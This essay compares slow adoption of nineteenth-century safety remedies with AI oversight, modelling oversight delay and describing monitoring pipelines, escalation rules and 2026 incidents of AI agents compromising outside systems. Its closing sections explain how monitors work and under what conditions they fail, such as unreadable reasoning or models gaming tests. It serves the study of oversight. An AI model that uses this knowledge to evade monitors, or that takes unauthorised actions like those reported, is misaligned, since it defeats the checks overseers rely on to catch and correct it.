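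The brake of 1869 did not work well on long freight trains. Air drained only from the front of the pipe, so the front cars braked first and the rear cars ran into them. Trials on the Burlington railway in 1886 and 1887 exposed the problem. Westinghouse solved it in 1887 with a wider pipe and a redesigned valve, which set the brakes almost at once along the whole train. For long freight trains, most of the delay before 1887 was therefore invention lag, although some western railways with mountain routes had found the earlier brake good enough to buy. By 1891, according to notes on railway history published by Stanford University, 75 to 80 percent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, two years before any federal law required them.

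Automatic couplers had a shorter invention lag. Eli Janney patented his in 1879, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*. Its two hooked halves closed together when the cars touched, so nobody had to stand between them. In 1888 the car builders' association secured a partial waiver of the patent rights, and Janney-type couplers became the standard.

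Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines and mixed with other companies' cars, so a railway that bought automatic couplers got little from them until the others did too. If a share $p$ of all cars have the new coupler and cars join trains at random, both cars in a pair have it with probability $p^2$. According to Webb's *The Economics of Railroad Construction*, fewer than 8 percent of cars and locomotives had automatic couplers in 1889. At 8 percent, fewer than one coupling in 150 would have been automatic on both sides. That share rises to 25 percent when half the cars have the coupler, and to 81 percent when 90 percent do. The first companies to buy therefore pay well before most of the benefit arrives. Real trains were not random mixtures, and a western railway that kept its cars on its own lines did better than this estimate. Usselman finds that most railways equipped their freight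 trains with air brakes only after they had developed ways to make technical decisions as an industry.

American railways took a long time to agree on a standard coupler, and in the year to June 1891 they were using 47 styles. That year, 2,660 railway employees died and 26,140 were injured. Coupling and uncoupling caused nearly 16 percent of the deaths and over 36 percent of the injuries. President Benjamin Harrison told Congress that trainmen faced as much danger as soldiers in wartime. Railways had generally opposed safety laws because of the cost, but they also disliked following different rules in each state. By 1891 almost everyone involved wanted some kind of federal action.

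Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. From January 1898, it banned cars without automatic couplers from interstate traffic and required enough power brakes on each train for the driver to control its speed. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. To address the coordination problem, the Act let a railway that had fitted its own cars with brakes refuse other companies' cars that lacked compatible ones. An injured worker also no longer lost his claim merely because he had stayed in the job knowing that the equipment was illegal.

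The railways then asked for more time because an economic depression had left them short of money. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, moved the deadline to August 1900. Four days after the new deadline, a brakeman named Johnson lost his hand in Utah while joining a locomotive to a dining car. Both vehicles had automatic couplers, but the two types would not connect with each other. The railway argued that it had complied. In 1904, the Supreme Court held that couplers had to work with those on any vehicle they met, according to the decision as reproduced by the legal publisher Justia.

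McDonald lists the yearly numbers of trainmen employed, killed and injured in coupling accidents, from which one can calculate rates:

| Year | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
| 1899 | 1.01 | 28.3 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

The drop in injuries from 1893 to 1894 was probably due more to the depression than to the law, because railways had hardly had time to fit new couplers. The drop from 1899 to 1901 is better evidence of the law's effect. Injuries fell by 60 percent just as the final deadline arrived, even though the economy had recovered and employment was rising. Better reporting of accidents in later years may hide some further improvement.

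The new equipment did not make the job safe overall. Aldrich reports in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that deaths from coupling and from falls or overhead obstructions while braking fell from 4.98 to 2.81 per 1,000 trainmen between 1889 and 1901. Deaths from all causes fell only from 8.52 to 7.35, because deaths from other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54, offsetting nearly half of the gain.

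According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, Congress passed an act in 1903 that required power brakes on half the cars in each train, and the Commission raised this to 75 percent in 1905 and 85 percent in 1910. Webb reports that by 1910, over 98 percent of railway equipment had train brakes and 99.3 percent had automatic couplers.

### Guards on factory machines

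A guard is a cover or fence that keeps hands, hair and clothing out of moving machinery. Making one required no scientific advance, and by 1844 British law required safeguards on moving parts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The job safety law of 1970* (1981) describes American factories after the Civil War as full of unguarded belts, pulleys and gears, with inexperienced and often very young workers around them. An 1872 Massachusetts state report described some of the resulting accidents.

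States began to pass factory laws, but the laws had little effect. A state typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand workshops, and juries often acquitted the manufacturers. Some officials didn't want inspection. In the 1880s, Connecticut's commissioner of labour statistics feared that compulsory inspection would antagonise employers and work less well than the companies' own checks, according to a history published by the US Department of Labor.

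Employers had little reason to buy guards because accidents cost them little. An injured worker had to sue, and usually lost if he had been careless, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if the court considered the danger a normal part of the job. Surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers killed in accidents recovered anything, and the average payment was about half a year's wages. *How factories were made safe*, an essay that draws heavily on Aldrich's research, describes how a hot pipe shot out of a furnace in a Pennsylvania steel mill and killed Angelo Guira, a worker of about seventeen. The company installed a guard plate afterwards.

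Workers' compensation required employers to pay a fixed amount for every injury at work, whoever was at fault, and workers gave up the right to sue. Germany introduced it in 1884 and Britain in 1897. New York passed the first American state law in 1910, and 44 states passed laws between 1911 and 1921. The cost of a death to the employer rose from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand. On the railways, where a federal liability law of 1908 had a similar effect, Aldrich estimates that the cost rose from roughly $200 to $2,000.

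Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine kills one operator in every 1,000 years of use and a guard for it costs $1 a year. If each death costs the owner $200, the expected cost of deaths is 20 cents a year, and an owner who cares only about money leaves the machine unguarded. If each death costs $2,000, the expected cost is $2 a year, and the same owner buys the guard even though it hasn't improved.

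Higher costs did bring improvements, however. Large companies set up safety departments, and the engineers who ran them came to believe that almost every accident was avoidable. They designed locks that kept a machine from starting until its guard was in place, automatic shut-offs, and reversing mechanisms that cleared a jam without anyone reaching in. Ford's engineers shared drawings of safer tools with the toolmakers. As buyers began to prefer safe equipment, manufacturers made guards standard, and eventually customers could no longer buy the tools without them. Compensation thus led companies to adopt simple guards sooner and to fund new inventions. Electric motors on individual machines also helped, by removing the shafts and belts that caught people's arms and clothing.

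Injury rates fell steeply. In the steel industry, by figures that the essay takes from Aldrich's *Safety First*, they went from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939, a fall of 88 percent. In cement they fell from 97.0 in 1909 to 4.3 in 1939. Safety work can't take all the credit, because workers also changed jobs less often and worked shorter weeks. New employees had far more accidents than experienced ones. At one steel company, people in their first 30 days had twelve times the company's average rate. After allowing for turnover and hours, Aldrich estimates that safety technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7 percent a year from 1926 to 1945. Over 19 years that compounds to about half:

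$$0.963^{19} \approx 0.49.$$

This estimate covers a different period from the steel figures, so it does not show that safety work caused half of steel's 88 percent.

The steel record also complicates the case for compensation. Aldrich's survey article gives a rate of 44.1 for 1910 to 1913. If that figure is comparable with the others, about half of the fall since 1907 came before most states had a compensation law in force. US Steel and some other large companies had started safety programmes before the new laws. They had the money to do so and the most to lose from bad publicity. But what happened at small companies supports the argument that incentives mattered. Aldrich finds that the laws had little effect on them. Their insurance premiums at first depended on their industry and hardly at all on their own accidents, so they gained little by preventing accidents.

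### Electrical wiring

According to The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*, electric light removed candles and gas flames from buildings, but at first it made fires more likely because the wires and fittings were poor. High-voltage lines also hung over the streets, and after several deaths, New York switched off most of its electric lighting for a time in the winter of 1889 to 1890 while workers moved the wires underground.

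The remedies came quickly. In 1881 New York's fire insurers issued rules for installing electric light, a year before Thomas Edison opened his first power station in the city. A British society of electrical engineers published its own rules in 1882. American insurers, engineers and manufacturers agreed on a national code in 1897. Insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories, which tested wires, switches and sockets. Buyers could hardly tell good insulation from bad without such tests, and in 1898 the laboratory published a list of products that had passed.

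Insurers had a direct interest in preventing fires because they paid for the damage. They could charge less for buildings that followed the rules, without waiting for a new law. But other companies used the scare for their own ends. Edison, whose company sold direct current, blamed the alternating current sold by his competitors. He also opposed burying the wires, though high-voltage lines of either kind were dangerous overhead.

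The general use of safe wiring is hard to date because new buildings could follow the code from the start, while old wires stayed in the walls of existing ones for decades. *No silver bullet* also warns against crediting any single remedy for the decline in fires, because cities gained better building materials, fire engines, alarms and exits over the same years.

### Was the remedy missing or merely unused?

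For each hazard, the table gives the year by which people had clearly recognised it, the year a remedy first worked, and the year that remedy came into general use. If a remedy first worked abroad, the table uses the foreign date, because others could have copied the remedy.

| Case | Hazard recognised | First workable remedy | General use | Years from remedy to use | What closed the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
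| Steamboat boilers, US | by 1838 | 1823 (French safety devices and inspection) | after 1871 | about 50 | Central federal inspection |
| Factory boilers, Britain | by 1817 | 1854 (frequent expert inspection) | 1880s, for about half | about 30 | Insurers |
| Factory boilers, US | by 1867 | 1854 (as in Britain) | after 1914 | over 60 | Engineers' code, at least in part |
| Air brakes, US passenger trains | 1860s | 1869 | about 1877 | 8 | Public concern and railways' own decisions |
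| Air brakes, US freight trains | 1860s | 1887 | 1900 to 1910 | 13 to 23 | Industry coordination and federal law |
| Automatic couplers, US | 1860s | 1879 (standard type 1888) | 1900 | 21 | Common standard and federal law |
| Machine guards, US | by 1872 | by 1844 | 1910s to 1930s | about 70 to 90 | Workers' compensation |
| Electrical wiring, US | by 1881 | 1881 (national code 1897) | no firm date | unknown | Fire insurers |

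Several of these dates depend on what counts as a remedy. If the steamboat remedy is the pressure test and the detailed American standards of 1852, the delay falls from about 50 years to about 20. The delay for the freight brake grows to between 31 and 41 years if it is measured from Westinghouse's 1869 patent.

Machine guards were available but unused. The same was mostly true of couplers, at least after 1888, when the industry had a standard type. The freight brake was not available until 1887. Boilers had valves and melting plates early on, but engineers had to learn how many explosions came from corrosion and wear, which an inspector can find but a valve does not prevent. Often the equipment existed, but no organisation set a common standard or checked that people followed it. The Steamboat Inspection Service, Underwriters Laboratories and the insurers' inspection departments were therefore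 safety inventions too, as were accident statistics. The Interstate Commerce Commission published its first accident figures in 1889 and 1890, and Aldrich credits them with showing beyond doubt how dangerous trainmen's work was.

The longest delays occurred where the people who could install the remedy did not bear most of the harm. Factory owners lost little when a worker lost an arm in a machine, until they had to pay compensation. Railways introduced new brakes quickly on passenger trains, where public concern about safety was already strong, but slowly on freight trains, where the victims were brakemen. The brake's technical faults and the mixing of freight cars explain part of that difference. British boiler owners fit the pattern less well, because an explosion destroyed their own property, yet in the 1860s most still did not have their boilers regularly inspected. They may have thought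 an explosion too unlikely to justify the expense.

Hazards that killed many people at once also got faster laws. Congress passed a law less than three months after the *Moselle* disaster of 1838, and another 33 days after the *Henry Clay* disaster. Coupling accidents maimed workers one at a time, and Congress didn't pass a law until 1893, 22 years after a Senate resolution called for an investigation of railway deaths. But the 1893 law, which came after the industry had tested brakes and agreed on a coupler, worked much better than the 1838 law, which was poor.

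### How much four cases can prove

Four cases can't establish how often safety inventions come late. If half of all safety remedies took decades to spread, four picked at random would all be slow one time in 16, which is not especially rare. Wiring is also not clearly slow, so only three of the four cases here count as slow.

These cases are not a random sample. Historians write about boilers and couplers because many people died before the remedy spread and because it eventually worked. Hazards that engineers fixed within a year leave little to write about, so delays look more common than they are. Remedies also look more reliable than they are, because a hazard that nobody ever fixed has no end date and can't appear in a table like this one. A railway manager in 1885 saw dozens of competing couplers and couldn't know that Janney's type would become the standard, though the remedy looks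 obvious in hindsight. The cases are also not independent, since most are American, they fall within about a century, and insurers were important in three.

These cases show that a good safety device does not always spread promptly once it exists, since machine guards did not. Comparisons within each case are more informative than the totals, because more of the circumstances are the same. Insured British boilers exploded about a third as often as boilers in general, passenger trains got air brakes decades before freight trains, and compensation laws made more difference in large factories than in small ones whose insurance premiums did not depend on their accident records. Each comparison has flaws, but in all of them the two groups had much the same technology but different incentives.

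## Does AI oversight resemble these earlier complements?

The delays in factories and on railways are a useful guide to AI oversight only where the causes are similar. Some of those causes are weaker for AI, which should shorten the delay, but others are stronger.

The economists Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes*, doubt that AI belongs in a class with electric power. They argue that it is becoming a large technical system, an infrastructure more like the internet than like a single invention such as the motor. It needs algorithms, computing power, data and a setting to work in, which different companies supply under different rules. Part of their case is dated, because they described AI programs that could mostly do one task each, but the point about systems still suggests a source of delay. An oversight tool that needs the cooperation of the developer,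 the company that rents out the computers and the customer may have to wait for the slowest of the three, much as one railway's automatic couplers were of little use until other railways had them. But Vannuccini and Prytkova also see market power concentrating among AI producers. A few developers should find it easier to agree on a standard than the American railways did when they had 47 styles of coupler in use.

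### Who gains

A company that pays for AI oversight keeps only part of the benefit, whereas a factory owner who paid for a redesigned plant kept the extra output. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitor costs a company $1 million a year and prevents $600,000 of damage to the company and $3 million of damage to other people. The monitor is worth far more than it costs, but the company loses $400,000 by buying it. If customers would pay an extra $500,000 for agents they can depend on, the company would gain $100,000 and so have reason to buy it.

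People disagree about how often customers will pay enough. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled systems make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is driverless cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, pulled ahead. Cruise expanded more aggressively and was due to shut down in 2025, and Uber had to sell a driverless-car unit that was notorious for lax safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety caused much of the difference. But the example covers only a few companies, and Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence, rather than because of customers' choices. Narayanan and Kapoor also give the counterexample of social media companies, which have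 arguably neglected the safety of their recommendation algorithms, partly because hardly anyone can trace a particular harm back to the product.

AI agents can fail in both ways. If the billing agent described earlier gets prices wrong, customers complain within a month, but if it damages another company's system, the victim may never find out whose agent did it. The split in benefits therefore lengthens the delay mostly for tools that protect outsiders from harms that are hard to trace. Oversight tools that make an agent more dependable for its buyer are fairly similar to factory redesign, and the seller has a good reason to develop them quickly.

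### Old capital

Old factories slowed the adoption of electric power because they still worked and their owners had already paid for them. An AI developer can install a new version of a monitor on thousands of servers overnight and discard very little. This should shorten the adoption lag considerably.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that electrification required changes not only to factory buildings but also to workplace organisation, hiring and training, which firms could work out only by experiment. Software does not speed up this experimentation much. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, in which people change how they work to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on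 any given day. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

An AI monitor has the same problem. A company can install the software in a night, but it could easily need months to find and train people to act on the warnings.

### A moving target

A rearranged factory floor kept its advantages as motors improved, but an oversight tool can lose its advantages as AI models improve, for example if new models stop writing out their reasoning in text that a monitor can read. The closest precedent is probably the air brake of 1869, which worked on passenger trains but not on long freight trains. But Westinghouse had years to redesign it, and freight trains changed more slowly than AI models, which improve every few months.

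Human overseers can also lose their skill, as the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes. People need expertise to check a system's work, and they keep that expertise by doing the work, which the system now does for them. A lawyer who has spent two years checking contracts that an AI drafted may overlook a missing clause that she would once have noticed. Meanwhile, the work is getting harder to check. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, human experts answer about 65 percent correctly. GPT-4's best result in late 2023 was 39 percent. The leading model in 2026 scores about 94 percent, so an expert who checks its answers will often be less accurate on the questions than the model is.

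The World Economic Forum's strongest figure on inattentive overseers comes from older research on pilots. In flight simulators, pilots made errors about 55 percent of the time when their automated aid was wrong and the correct information was available to check. That rate is alarming, but it doesn't measure how much skill people lose by overseeing AI agents. The proposed remedy is regular practice without the system, as pilots have, which takes up some of the time a company bought the system to save.

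Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, arguing that progress in AI improves the detection of deception as well as deception itself, and that defenders have the advantage of being able to examine a system's internals. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different tools. An automated monitor can improve whenever its owner installs a better model, while a human reviewer learns no faster than before. Even so, continuing changes in AI lengthen the delay overall, because developers may have to reinvent a tool that already worked, whereas a factory owner had to wait for a good layout only once.

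### What a delay costs

A manufacturer who waited twenty years to rearrange the machines lost output only until the new plant was running. If a company runs AI agents for two years without adequate oversight, some of the damage may be impossible to undo. High stakes ought to make people act sooner, but Congress passed its steamboat laws only after boilers had exploded and boats had burned, so that pressure may come too late to prevent the first disasters.

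All of this assumes that companies use agents before the oversight is ready. A company that keeps agents away from its billing system until it has a working monitor loses only the savings the agents would have brought, which puts it in the same position as the manufacturer with the old layout. The harm from late oversight therefore depends heavily on whether companies wait for it before using agents.

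### Does use wait for oversight?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI oversight mostly does resemble these earlier complements in safety-critical work. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption and diffusion as separate stages. Methods can improve suddenly, but the later stages are slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more conditions and collect more data for further improvements. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

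They expect organisations to treat other AI systems the same way, giving a system important decisions only after it has done well on less important ones. An organisation would stop using a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly, long before putting it in charge of a factory. On this view, risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and slow deployment leaves time to respond.

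If this is right, demand for oversight grows with use rather than with capability. If a model became twice as good at diagnosis but hospitals gave it no new decisions, they would need no more oversight than before. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the invention lag to be short, because other fields already have many of the tools. Cybersecurity has the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires, and safety engineering has circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a set limit. In the guide they write that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. However, they leave military AI out of their analysis, want regulation wherever market incentives are too weak, and accept that regulators could be too late to intervene if adoption is very rapid.

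After another year and a half of fast progress, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. In medicine, for instance, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years.

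Clinical trials are a form of oversight, and the law generally keeps new drugs off the market until they pass, so in this case use does wait for oversight. But Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing can become faster, since slow testing also delays treatments. A faster trial improves oversight if it stays as reliable, but if it becomes less reliable, patients lose some of the protection that the wait gave them.

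Slow adoption helps oversight keep up only if someone uses the extra time to prepare, and organisations that are slow to adopt AI can also be slow to prepare for overseeing it. A hospital that takes five years to start using a diagnostic agent has five years to train staff to supervise it, but it may not start the training until the agent arrives.

The historical cases mostly suggest that people don't voluntarily delay using a technology until safety remedies are available. Steamboats, freight trains and factory machines were in general use decades before their safety remedies were. Narayanan and Kapoor name steamboats, along with mining and meatpacking, as industries where companies competed by cutting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Companies seem to wait when a licence, a law or the threat of paying damages forces them to, as with driverless cars and new drugs. These pressures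 usually don't delay the use of a coding agent on a company's own servers, even if it can delete every customer record.

### Use inside the developers

A further objection is that some risks arise inside AI developers, before anyone else has adopted the system. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their use is growing faster than other teams'. The agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's models were under evaluation when they compromised other organisations' systems in 2026, so slow adoption by customers would not have protected those organisations.

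Heavy internal use may also speed up capabilities. METR examined how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of speed-up, and the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence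 METR found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so an AI system can't remove them by improving its own design. Faster research at Anthropic doesn't make a hospital change its procedures any sooner. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI.

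Some evidence suggests that AI cannot yet do all of that research. Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. These results are stronger evidence against full automation of research than against the risk inside developers, because an agent with poor research judgement can still damage the code it works on and may be more likely to do so.

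Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds up fairly well for outside users in licensed fields, but poorly for developers. A developer can put a new model to work within days, on jobs as consequential as writing the code for its successor. If a developer's use of agents on its own code counts as deployment, then risks still arise only at deployment, but that deployment isn't slow. Developers' demand for oversight probably follows capability and computing budgets quite closely, while hospitals' demand may trail them by years.

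### The arithmetic of delay

How much a delay matters depends on how fast demand grows in the meantime. Suppose that oversight demand is $D_0$ today and doubles every $d$ months. After $t$ months it is

$$D(t) = D_0\,2^{t/d}.$$

Engineers begin work today on a tool that is just large enough for today's demand, and it comes into use $L$ months later. Here $L$ includes both the time to invent the tool and the time to adopt it. On arrival the tool can handle $D_0$, but demand has grown to $D_0\,2^{L/d}$, so the share it covers is

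$$\frac{D_0}{D_0\,2^{L/d}} = 2^{-L/d}.$$

If demand doubles every six months and a tool sized for current demand takes 24 months, demand will be 16 times as large when the tool is ready, and the tool will cover one sixteenth of it. If the tool takes six months, it will cover half. Cutting the delay by three quarters therefore raises coverage eightfold.

The share of the need that a complement covers on arrival depends only on $L/d$, the ratio of its delay to the time the need takes to double. If factories' need for electric power had doubled every 20 years, a complement that took 40 years would have covered a quarter of the need on arrival. An oversight tool that takes 12 months also covers a quarter if demand doubles every six months. A one-year delay in oversight can therefore leave as large a share uncovered as a delay of decades in electric power.

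Now suppose that engineers keep building new tools, each sized for demand at the time they start, and that the delay never changes. The covered share then stays at $2^{-L/d}$ forever. The uncovered amount is

$$U(t) = D(t)\left(1 - 2^{-L/d}\right),$$

which doubles every $d$ months, just as demand does. The table starts from a demand of 100 checks a night, which doubles every six months.

| Month | Demand | Uncovered, 6-month delay | Uncovered, 24-month delay |
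| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 1,600 | 800 | 1,500 |
| 36 | 6,400 | 3,200 | 6,000 |
| 48 | 25,600 | 12,800 | 24,000 |

With the six-month delay, the company covers half of its demand in every row, but the number of missing checks grows sixteenfold in two years. To hold that number steady, the company would have to halve the uncovered share each time demand doubled. This would mean cutting its delay from six months to about two and a half, then to a little over one month six months later. So people who say oversight is keeping pace and people who say it is falling further behind may be looking at the same figures.

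### How fast does demand double?

Demand for oversight has no standard measure. The best-known measure of capability growth is METR's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a human when an AI system has a 50% chance of completing it. According to Newsroom America, METR's plot showed this length doubling every four months. In its November 2026 update, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Using the four-month doubling time as a rough stand-in for growth in demand for oversight inside AI developers gives $d = 4$.

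| Delay | Share covered if demand doubles every 6 months | Share covered if demand doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 63% | 50% |
| 6 months | 50% | 35% |
| 12 months | 25% | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 6.3% | 1.6% |

The four-month figure holds up reasonably well as a description of METR's test results. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the calculation while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 24-month delay, changing $d$ by up to 10 percent puts the covered share between 1.0 and 2.3 percent. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the results.

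Equal doublings may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are hardly easier for AI than thirty-minute ones. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's own researchers see measurement as a growing problem, and titled their update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

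AI may also perform differently in real work than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. An error in level alone wouldn't affect the doubling time. But Naam also finds that the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated, which would mean a larger $d$. If demand doubled every eight months instead of every four, a tool with a 24-month delay would cover one eighth of it on arrival instead of one sixty-fourth.

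Acceleration would have the opposite effect. If demand starts to grow twice as fast, $d$ halves, $L/d$ doubles and the covered share is squared, so one half becomes 1/4 and one sixteenth becomes 1/256. This assumes that the delay stays the same. If AI also helped engineers build oversight tools twice as fast, the share would not change.

Task length is only a proxy for the demand for oversight, because it leaves out how many agents are running and how often they make mistakes.

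### Where the model misleads

The model treats a tool as having a fixed size, like a power station, but much oversight software can cover more with more computing power. Suppose a monitor can check every action an agent takes and needs 5 percent as much computing as the agent. A company with a hundred times as many agents needs a hundred times as much computing for monitoring, but that is still 5 percent of what the agents use. The monitor may take a long time to arrive, but it covers every action once it is in use.

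The delay still matters in this case, because nobody checks the actions that agents take before the monitor arrives. If $D_0$ is the number of checks needed per month at the start, the total missed during the wait is

$$\int_0^L D_0\,2^{t/d}\,dt = \frac{d}{\ln 2}\,D_0\left(2^{L/d} - 1\right).$$

If demand for checks doubles every six months, waiting 24 months for a monitor leaves about 130 times the starting month's demand unchecked, while waiting six months leaves about 9 times. The shorter delay prevents more than 90% of the missed checks, even though both monitors eventually cover everything.

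Engineers who know that demand is growing can also build for the demand they expect when the tool arrives. With a 24-month delay, they would need to build 16 times today's capacity if demand doubles every six months, and 64 times if it doubles every four. That may be feasible for software. Planning for a kind of behaviour that no existing system shows is much harder, because extra capacity doesn't help if it is the wrong kind.

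The formula also counts every check as equally important. But a company that can check only one sixteenth of its agents' actions can check deletions and payments first and let harmless commands through. If that sixteenth carried three quarters of the expected damage, the company would cover most of the risk. However, it has to know beforehand which actions are dangerous, and a capable agent might do damage through steps that look routine.

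In other respects the model is too kind. It assumes that the tool works as well on arrival as it would have when engineers designed it. Suppose that new models make the tool less effective, so that its effectiveness halves every $h$ months. The covered share on arrival is then

$$2^{-L/d} \times 2^{-L/h} = 2^{-L\left(\frac{1}{d}+\frac{1}{h}\right)}.$$

With a six-month delay, a six-month doubling time and an $h$ of 12 months, the tool covers 35 percent of demand instead of 50. More computing power can make up for the growth in demand, but not for a monitor that no longer detects what it was built to detect.

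The basic formula is most accurate for human reviewers and auditors, because they can't be copied like software. If a company hired enough trainees to review all of its agents' current work and took three years to train them, demand for review would double nine times at the four-month rate, and the trainees could review only about one five-hundredth of the work. Demand may well not keep doubling that fast, but even if it doubled every eight months, they could review less than a twentieth.

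## Are monitoring and containment tools keeping pace?

The harm a delay does depends on its length, and some evidence about that length appeared in 2026. AI agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet, and the organisations running them published accounts of when the incidents happened, how they came to light and what they installed afterwards.

### How monitoring works

To delete a table, the billing agent passes the command to the software around it, which runs the command and returns the result. That software logs every command and result, along with the agent's reasoning if the developer can read it.

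An automated reviewer reads the log, and developers may use several reviewers in a row. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with activation probes, small detectors that read the numbers inside a model while it computes. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end. The later stages use more computing power, so they examine only what the earlier ones pass on.

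A hypothetical example shows why this arrangement helps. Suppose a company's agents run a million commands a day, and ten of them are harmful. A detector that uses little computing flags nine of the ten, along with 1 percent of the harmless commands, or about 10,000 false alarms. A stronger reviewer then reads only the flagged commands and passes on 90 percent of the harmful ones and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Staff receive about 108 alerts, of which eight are real. Even if the reviewer needs half as much computing as the agent for each command it reads, it adds only about 0.5 percent to total computing, because it reads about a hundredth of the commands. But each stage misses about one harmful command, so two of the ten get through.

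A reviewer can check an agent's command before or after it runs. Checking afterwards doesn't slow the agent down, but by then the command may have deleted a database table. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, which looks for attempts to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors judge a whole session, because a command may look harmless on its own. OpenAI built one after a model misbehaved in long sessions inside the company. It can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

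Serious alerts require a rule for who decides and how quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule under which the safety, security and research teams convene when a critical security boundary has likely been breached. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The log also lets people investigate later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of past AI activity for unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

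People are often the slowest part of the process. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, faster than it could check them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one. In April the company froze changes for about a month and rebuilt its review process, and during the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Even so, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. That mistake is easy to make when there are a hundred false alarms for every eight real ones, as in the example above. The need for oversight clearly outgrew capacity for a time, though what the company mainly lacked was people to judge the warnings.

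### What monitoring depends on

The fullest study of whether these methods will last is *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which AISI published in May 2026. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature, and analysed how today's methods could stop working.

AISI's summary names four places where overseers can look for evidence. Each is useful only while AI systems keep a certain property.

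| Source of evidence | What overseers examine | What has to remain true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal activations | The model's internal computations | People can interpret the model's internal representations |
| Chain of thought | The text a model produces while it works | The model reasons in text |
| External actions | What the system does to the outside world | The model has limited ability to game tests of its behaviour |
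| Communication between agents | The messages AI systems exchange | The agents write in a form people can read |

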